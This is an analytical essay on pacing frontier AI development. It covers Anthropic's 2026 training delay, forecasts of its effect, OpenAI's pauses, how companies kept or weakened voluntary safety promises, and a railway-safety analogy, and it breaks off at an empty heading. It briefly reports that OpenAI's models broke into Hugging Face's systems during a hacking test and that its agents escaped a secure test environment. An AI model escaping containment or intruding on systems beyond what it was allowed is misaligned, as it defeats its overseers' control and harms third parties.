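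The promise might soon have mattered. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a share-sale filing that it had met its remaining threshold for automated research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

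Under the policy in force until February, a model that sped up AI research this much would have needed protection against state-backed thieves. Without that protection, Anthropic would have had to either pause or invoke the exception and make its case to the US government. When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it may have been only one generation of models away from that choice.

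## How much delay and cost a leading developer can absorb

The argument against stopping alone assumes that a developer has little *slack*, which is the delay or cost it can absorb before it loses its position. A company with a year's lead and plenty of cash could spend months on safety work and still finish first, while one with a two-week lead and loans to repay could hardly wait at all. The best test so far is Anthropic's delay of its next model, which Dario Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, nine months after the company dropped its promise to pause.

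### Months, money and people

Researchers can estimate a developer's lead by counting the months between its model first reaching a certain score on a set of tests and a rival's model matching that score. In January 2026, the research institute Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models this way, using a scale that combines many tests. It found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

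The gaps between American companies are smaller. In late 2025, three of them released new top models within about three weeks: Google's Gemini 3 on 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing a year later that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei did not explain how he estimated these gaps, and a close race makes his company's delay look more generous. But his figure for China is fairly close to Epoch's.

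Comparisons of released models miss anything a company hasn't released. A lead measured in months also shrinks when research speeds up, because a rival can close the same gap in ability sooner. If progress becomes twice as fast, a four-month lead becomes two months.

The financial cost of a delay is easier to estimate. When a training run is late, customers keep paying for existing models, so Anthropic would keep its current revenue, about $81 billion a year by Parekh's November estimate, and lose only what the next model would have added. If that model would have added $40 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost about $4.6 billion. Anthropic could easily cover that with the more than $81 billion it had raised in its share sale eleven days before the announcement. The loss would be larger if a rival launched something better in those six weeks, since some of the customers who left would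 not come back.

Staff might leave a company that slows down, but many AI researchers seem to want a slower pace. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the call for ways to slow frontier AI that Amodei and Kaplan joined. But they asked for a joint slowdown, so their signatures don't show that they would stay at a company that slowed down alone.

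To encourage his "race to the top", Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic.

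### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company would use the time mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

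Constantin describes three other measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which has delayed some launches. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. It is also moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to alignment, security and safeguards work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

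Most of Anthropic's other work continued. The company kept selling its existing models, and its researchers could still use them to look for better ways of building AI. The 14-day wait affects only the newest model.

*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises a proposal by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to start the waiting period only when a company releases the model to the public. Under Anthropic's current rules, the company could withhold a model because its filters are too weak, yet start using the same model to build its successor on the fifteenth day. Patel argues that using a model to improve AI is riskier than releasing it, so a company that can't safely release a model shouldn't use it to improve AI either. Under his rule, Anthropic would lose research progress as well as sales by withholding a model.

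### Six weeks out of a few months

If rivals keep the same pace, the effect of a six-week delay depends on how far ahead the company was. The table assumes that the finished model is also delayed by the full six weeks.

| Lead before the delay | Position afterwards | Extra wait before anyone has a model that good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 weeks behind | None |
| 1 month | About 2 weeks behind | About 4 weeks |
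| 2 months | About 3 weeks ahead | 6 weeks |
| 3 months | About 7 weeks ahead | 6 weeks |
| 4 months | About 11 weeks ahead | 6 weeks |

If Anthropic had a three-month lead over other American companies, the delay would use up almost half of it, and Anthropic would still be first. The same delay would use up only about 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese models. Amodei's description of the delay as "very substantial" is therefore reasonable for the race between American companies, but less so for the race with China.

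The extra wait in the last column is never longer than the lead, because it ends when a rival catches up. But a short delay by a clear leader can have its full effect even if nobody copies it.

### Why the estimated effect is only a few days

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller figure than six weeks. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

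The project's computer model represents AI development as a loop in which research produces better AI, which speeds up research. Forecasters can add a policy to the model and see how much later AI reaches milestones such as being able to do all AI research without people. Because nobody knows how strong the feedback will be, they repeat this under many assumptions and report the median result.

Delaying one training run by six weeks can set Anthropic's research back by only a few days, because the research continues during the delay. As a simple illustration, which is not the project's own calculation, suppose the delayed model would have made that research 6 per cent faster. Working without it for 42 days would put the researchers behind by 6 per cent of that time, or about two and a half days.

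Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, although it looks like a smaller sacrifice. This assumes the company keeps to it throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, so that it applies to one new model after another. Lifland estimates that the wait would then delay AI able to do all AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

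*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. It estimates a delay of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait, which is the shorter end of the range Amodei wants to see in law. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

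These forecasts depend on contested assumptions about how much AI will speed up research, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The reasoning is more solid. If a company postpones a training run but keeps its researchers, computers and existing models working, it delays a product much more than it slows research.

Anthropic's private cost therefore looks large and the effect on the field looks small partly because the two estimates measure different things. Amodei was counting the weeks of delay to Anthropic's next model, while Lifland was counting the days of delay before AI in general becomes dangerous. Measured by research progress, Anthropic has probably lost only days as well. It could still lose sales, because customers choose between finished products. The delay may also be worth more than the forecast implies, because its main purpose was to improve security and alignment before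 training the next model, and six weeks could help a lot with that.

### Would it help if rivals followed?

If OpenAI and Google also delayed their next pretraining runs by six weeks, Anthropic would keep its lead and avoid most of the competitive harm from its own delay. But dangerous capabilities would probably still arrive only a few days later if all three companies continued their research. To gain more time, an agreement would have to slow research as well as delay training runs.

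Agreement among rivals matters more for long delays. As Gould and Bostock point out, Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead he thinks American companies have over China. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. On either view, a leader could delay for as long as competition allows and still not have enough time, unless its rivals slowed down too.

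If American developers slow down, Chinese developers might slow down somewhat too, even without an agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation (training a model on another model's answers) and could also steal algorithms or weights. If American companies improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. A six-week American delay would then reduce the lead over China by less than six weeks, although nobody knows how much less.

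A company could also use a short pause to find out whether its rivals will follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a company stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody joins it. This would limit the cost in advance. Anthropic's delay is also short and also moves staff to safety work, but its end depends on Anthropic's own progress, not on what its rivals do.

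### OpenAI's pauses and its reply

OpenAI had already slowed down, though after security failures. In July, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

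Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models for deployment. This kind of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also shifted resources to safety. But it had launched Astra by 11 September.

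OpenAI stopped training again in late September after its agents escaped from a supposedly secure test environment despite the new security (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). It resumed in October after cutting off internet access during frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

Demand for OpenAI's products seemed strong at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Astra was using so much computing power in September that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company turning customers away loses few sales if its next model is late, and pausing training can free computers to serve existing customers. A developer can therefore be most able to absorb a delay just after a successful launch.

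OpenAI's pauses also reduced how much ground Anthropic lost by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI had lost about six weeks to its safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic's delay would leave the two companies roughly where they had stood in the summer. This is only an outsider's guess, but it shows that the ground a company loses depends on its rivals' delays as well as its own.

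The leading companies had already endorsed a slower pace in principle. Parekh (2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down on the day he made it in September. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rivals.

Hours after the November announcement, OpenAI responded with proposals rather than a matching delay. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

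OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a more specific limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other proposals, partly because developers could game the measure.

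Google DeepMind did not appear to be slowing down. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, the company had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. For Anthropic, the size of that disadvantage depends partly on what Google does in the six weeks.

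### Critics who see little cost

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything by pausing. It might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and planned to spend its time and computing on the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the company's schedule. A third commenter replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators who have begun working with Anthropic may also be able to check, since they are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees. The staff moves are better evidence that Anthropic gave something up, because senior researchers who work on security are not building the next model.

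Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, accepts that the measures are real but considers them hopelessly small. He assumes that six more generations of models will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days then add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate, which allows research to continue during the waits. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay however it can, whether or not its rivals do the same. His objection is strongest against the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Anthropic has room to wait longer if its estimate of its own lead is right, though it would have less of that lead left for later delays.

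Investors didn't seem worried either. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, a week after dipping below their initial price of $83. Investors may have thought the delay would cost little, or hoped that new laws would slow Anthropic's rivals too. We can't tell which from one morning's trading, and it is weak evidence of how shareholders would react to a year's delay. But it shows that a listed company can announce a short safety delay without an immediate fall in its share price.

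Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company in the near term. Its best-known sacrifice was not releasing a chatbot that it had before ChatGPT came out.

### The chatbot Anthropic held back in 2022

According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when Claude's capabilities were no longer very new to the public.

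Anthropic could wait to release Claude in 2022 because it had raised $580 million that April, had few customers to lose, and had made none of the enormous computing commitments it has now. But waiting probably hurt it a great deal. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within about two months, and its name became almost a synonym for AI. Anthropic has never caught up with ChatGPT among consumers.

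Nobody knows how much of that success Anthropic would have had if it had released Claude first. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular, and an early Claude might have attracted little attention. Anthropic lost a market but stayed at the frontier. It recovered by selling mainly to businesses, and by November 2026 Parekh put its revenue above OpenAI's.

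It is uncertain how much Anthropic slowed the field by holding back Claude in 2022, but the effect could have been much larger than a few days. ChatGPT convinced investors and rival companies that chatbots were very valuable, and Google rushed to launch its own. If releasing Claude would have had the same effect, Anthropic postponed the race by up to about half a year. Holding back a model could do that in 2022 because most competitors did not yet know how valuable chatbots were. By November 2026 they all knew, so Anthropic's delay then gave none of them a reason to start later.

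## Voluntary safety promises: which were kept, weakened or dropped

Anthropic held back a chatbot in 2022 and delayed a training run in 2026, but a critic could cite two times the company backed away from a promise. To avoid relying on selected examples, several groups of researchers have scored many companies against the same list of promises. The scores mostly measure what companies have published, so they are better evidence of which companies have made an effort than of which would keep a promise against their own interests.

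### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and publishing a report with each significant new model. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues.

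Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published up to the end of 2024 for evidence that the answer to each question was yes. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on about three-quarters. The whole group discussed the rest.

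The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged 41.

Scores varied widely between commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was about 17 per cent. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks. Watermarking of AI-made images and sound had the highest average, 92 per cent, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

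A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Nobody knows how many of these actions the companies would have taken without the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a promise, which would go a long way toward answering that question.

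### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. According to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

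The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of their commitments. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

Some companies later published the frameworks they had promised. Four more companies had signed since the summit, bringing the total to twenty, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By that December, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six that had not, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published other kinds of documents. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in the summer of 2026, two years after they promised one.

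*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines what the twelve frameworks commit each company to do. The researchers, from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33 per cent and the median company 18 per cent. The researchers deducted marks for wording such as "may consider", which most companies used when describing whether they would pause development.

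The scores are low partly because the standard compares a new industry with one that has decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third, but its placing deserves less weight than the others because, as the paper discloses, SaferAI helped write its framework.

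OpenAI scored 83 per cent in one of these studies and 33 per cent in the other because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for adequate public evidence that a company had taken a step, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how thorough and binding its written policy was. A headline score therefore depends more on the scoring method than on the company.

### The AI Safety Index

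The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do, including test results, lawsuits over harm to users, and military work, as well as published policies. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its preparations to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

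The reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic in February, had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

The grades still depend heavily on the companies' own accounts. The Institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are true. For example, it lists Anthropic's framework as mostly put into practice because Anthropic said so in a survey. Five of the nine companies completed the survey, and the other four ranked lowest. Those four may be the least careful, or they may have lost marks because the reviewers had less information about them.

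Axios points out that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their grades are probably stricter than other experts would give, though this matters less for comparing companies with each other. Mistral complained that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose business customers add their own safety controls. That is a reasonable objection to some of the tests, but it doesn't explain the missing framework.

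A company's place in one year does not predict its place later, either. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* has scored six companies on openness every year since 2023. Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 and fifth and sixth in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second.

### Five promises and what they cost

None of these researchers set out to measure what it cost a company to keep its word. That requires following particular promises over time.

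The oldest of these promises is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work, and suggests that the promise might apply once a rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. It has never announced that one was, so it has not had to give anything up to keep the promise. Some people at Anthropic would presumably say that their company now qualifies, but OpenAI has raised money and signed contracts on the assumption that it will go on competing.

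In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team for controlling superhuman AI that Jan Leike helped lead. Because the promise didn't cover computing power secured later, it would shrink as a share of OpenAI's total as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 5 a year, which would be only 0.5% of the total if that later reached 1,000. Even so, *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had not told the team how to calculate the fifth. It had just disbanded the team, ten months into the four years. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge as covering safety work across the whole company, which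 is a much easier target because it can include work that any developer needs to do to sell its products.

Several companies promised the White House that they would publish a safety report with each significant new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. These reports are called system cards or model cards. OpenAI released deep research, an agent that writes long reports from web searches, on 2 February 2025 and published its system card 23 days later. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that the model was not at the frontier. That explanation was defensible, because the promise covered only models more powerful than the best ones available in mid-2023 or later, depending on how one reads it. But if a company decides which of its models count as significant, it can exempt any release.

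Google has less of an excuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models when Google released it in March 2025, but the company published its model card, a short one, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental, but members of the public were already using the model, so that label did not reduce the risk. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. xAI had promised in its own framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 that July without a model card and published one about six weeks later.

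Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards are the best example of a promise that was kept. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans, which it called non-binding, for filters that would check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past conversations, and quick fixes when someone bypassed the filters. It introduced the safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and still promises to keep them in place.

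An early version of Anthropic's filters increased the computing needed to answer requests by about 24 per cent and blocked some harmless questions, which particularly annoys biologists. By January 2026 Anthropic had reduced the extra computing to around 1 per cent, making the promise much easier to keep.

The other half of ASL-3 is security against theft. Just before the launch, Anthropic loosened this requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The original standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the 2024 plans had included an insider-threat programme and mock attacks by insiders.

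Unlike the others, Meta's promise was about openness. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI the path forward in an essay, and Meta released the weights of its largest model the same day. He had said earlier that year that Meta would stop publishing its models if they became too dangerous. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. When Meta launched its next leading model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, it did not release the weights but said it hoped to publish later versions.

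Zuckerberg's stated reason may be sincere, but Meta also had a commercial reason, because by then it was spending enormous sums on AI and had more to lose by giving the results away. This is the only promise whose end probably made misuse harder. Meta's separate promise to withhold dangerous models is untested, because the company has not said that any model was too dangerous to release.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Outcome by December 2026 | Company's explanation |
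|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: help a careful rival that is close to success | None so far | Untested | None needed |
| OpenAI: a fifth of its 2023 computing for one alignment team | Scarce chips | Overridden within a year | Pledge covers all safety work |
| OpenAI: a safety report with each significant model | Staff time, later launches | Weakened | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Google: the same | The same | Weakened | The release was experimental |
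| Anthropic: ASL-3 filters | Computing, blocked customers | Held | None needed |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 security | Limits on staff access | Weakened before it took effect | Few employees could steal a model |
| Meta: publish the weights of its best models | Lost sales, help to rivals | Overridden | New safety concerns |

### What the lasting promises have in common

These cases give little support to the idea that the cheapest promises last longest. A safety report takes some weeks of staff time, which is trivial beside the cost of training a model, yet OpenAI and Google did not always publish one on time. Anthropic kept its filters even though they added about a quarter to the computing bill. The timing of a cost may matter as much as its size. A report is due on launch day, when every week of delay is expensive, whereas a company can spread the cost of a filter over years of sales.

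Companies did somewhat better on promises that outsiders can check, mainly because they fixed their breaches. Critics quickly noticed the missing reports for deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and all three reports appeared within about six weeks. By contrast, outsiders could not check how many chips OpenAI gave its alignment team, and they learned of the shortfall only after the team was gone, when people who knew the team talked to a journalist.

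ASL-3 allows a closer comparison because Anthropic made both parts of the promise at the same time. It kept the filters, which anyone can test by trying to get past them, but narrowed its defences against its own staff, which hardly anyone outside can inspect. The two parts differ in other ways too, since insiders are much harder to stop. Still, outside checking is the best-supported explanation here. The true gap between promises that outsiders can check and those they can't is probably larger than it appears, because breaches of the second kind may go unnoticed for a long time.

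Building a safeguard into a product also seems to help a company keep its promise. A filter runs on every request until an engineer removes it, whereas OpenAI's alignment team had to ask for chips repeatedly, and a manager could refuse each time. Watermarks also keep running by default, and the companies that make images or sound scored well on them. But a company is more likely to build in a safeguard that it already expects to keep, which may partly explain why these safeguards last.

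The case that a permanent team helps keep promises is weaker. OpenAI's alignment team had a promised budget and a company founder as co-leader, but it lasted less than a year. A team can do little to protect a promise about its own resources when the people who control those resources want them for something else. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had an executive clearly responsible for its framework. Anthropic kept its filters but dropped its commitment to pause.

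The filters are open to outside testing, built into the product, maintained by a standing team and now inexpensive to run, and this record doesn't show which of those features explains why they survived. Most of the promises date from 2023 or later, and all come from companies whose revenue was growing fast, so there is no evidence yet of what happens to a filter when sales fall. The five promises are also well known, some because a company broke them, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all safety promises fail. That estimate would require a complete list of promises, including those that companies kept without telling anyone, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

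### Slipping without a decision

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that standards can also slip without anyone deciding to lower them. In normalization of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people repeatedly depart from a safety rule without anything bad happening, until they treat the departure as normal.

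Before *Challenger*'s last launch in January 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle came back safely, managers became more confident that the damage was acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers had once had to show that a launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

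The managers were competent and believed the launch was safe, but the shuttles' 24 safe flights in a row were weak evidence for that. If a fault had a 4 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be about 38 per cent.

Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are vulnerable to the same mistake each time they release a model and nothing terrible happens. They add that deadlines make caution look like an obstacle, that warnings get lost between departments, and that inspectors become too close to the people they inspect. Their example of the last problem is Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the plane's safety certification on behalf of the American regulator, and AI developers also mostly certify their own models.

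Some of the record looks like drift of this kind. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several lapses in its first year under its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, so it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required, so it changed the policy to note the problem. Anthropic judged that the lapses had created little risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. Each change was sensible but also moved the rule towards what the company was already doing.

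Google DeepMind made similar changes in 2025, when it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the company no longer promises to update a model's safety argument after release, but says that it may do so. Version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function" instead of naming the councils that would review decisions. It also lets the company consider how much risk it adds beyond what competitors already create. Google DeepMind did not explain these changes.

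xAI's changes are harder to excuse. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. This looks less like gradual drift than like a company changing a rule that its product had failed, though only people inside xAI would know.

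Drift is a poor explanation for other cases. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in a single, deliberate step and published a long explanation. OpenAI's computing pledge falls between drift and a deliberate break, because managers repeatedly refused requests and the company never announced that the pledge was over.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. They chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, so their cases can't show how often drift leads to disaster. AI companies also talk about safety far more than NASA or Boeing did. Most importantly, companies that are learning which rules work could make the same revisions. Some revisions do make rules stricter. Anthropic added a new weapons threshold in March 2025 and gave its independent trust more control over outside reviews in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's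 update with covering new risks, including manipulation of users.

The paper proposes a way to tell learning from drifting standards. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety. If standards are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, and the wording should become more permissive over time. This is a good test, but it will be hard to apply to frontier AI. The leading companies released new models so close together in late 2025 that almost any revision that season would have followed a rival's launch. New models also produce much of the new information about safety, so a revision that follows a launch could fit either explanation.

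It might be more useful to check whether a company loosens a rule shortly before it would have to follow it. Anthropic changed its insider standard eight days before it had to meet it, and xAI removed its thresholds a month after a model had passed them. These are only two cases, and companies naturally reread a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it. Anyone with the dates of other changes could check more cases.

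The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If a company is under pressure from rivals, it needs those rivals to accept the same limits, but if its own standards are drifting, it can do a good deal alone. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies answer every safety objection in writing, demand fresh evidence of safety for each new model, and let someone outside the product hierarchy stop a launch. The leading companies have been slow to give outsiders to that hierarchy the power to stop a launch. The Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

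## Rules that bind all rivals: standards, laws and conditional promises

A safety measure that would lose a company customers if it acted alone may do it little harm if every rival has to adopt the same measure. In the race model, teams cut back on safety to beat the others, and a minimum standard for everyone limits how much they can gain that way. American railways had a similar problem in the 1880s. They had agreed on a safer design for the couplers that joined freight cars, but most cars went without it until a law set a deadline.

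### Why no railway switched alone

American railway brakemen used to stand between two cars as they came together, guide a link into place and drop a pin through it to join them. Many lost fingers or hands, and some were crushed to death. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that locked when the cars met. The Pennsylvania Railroad adopted it for passenger cars in 1876 but kept links and pins on its 13,697 freight cars, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*.

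Passenger cars mostly stayed on their own railway, but freight cars travelled across different companies' lines so that goods didn't have to be unloaded between them. An automatic coupler protected a brakeman only if the next car had one too. If a tenth of all freight cars have automatic couplers and trains mix cars at random, only 1 per cent of adjacent pairs (0.1 × 0.1) couple automatically. The share rises to 25 per cent if half the cars have them and 81 per cent if nine-tenths do. The first railway to convert therefore pays the full cost of its couplers but gets almost no benefit.

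Accidents also cost railways little. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, estimates that a worker's death cost a railway perhaps $200. At that rate, the 310 coupling deaths recorded for 1893 cost the industry about $62,000, plus whatever it paid the injured. Railway lobbyists estimated that fitting safety couplers and air brakes would cost $25 million to $30 million.

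The air brake, which let the engineer slow a whole train from the locomotive, had spread just as unevenly. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, notes that 95 per cent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes in 1889, compared with less than 8 per cent of freight cars. He argues that railways lost much of their freedom to choose their own equipment because they exchanged freight cars, and that most adopted the freight brake only after finding ways to act together.

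For couplers, they tried to do this through the Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired cars. It tested the better designs from 1885 and chose the Janney type as its standard in 1887. This settled which coupler to buy, when inventors had patented more than 4,000. The next year the manufacturer gave up part of Janney's patent so that competitors could make compatible couplers without paying a fee. But the standard was only a recommendation, and in 1888 fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers. The railways had had only a year to convert their cars, but they don't seem to have hurried.

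### A deadline for everyone

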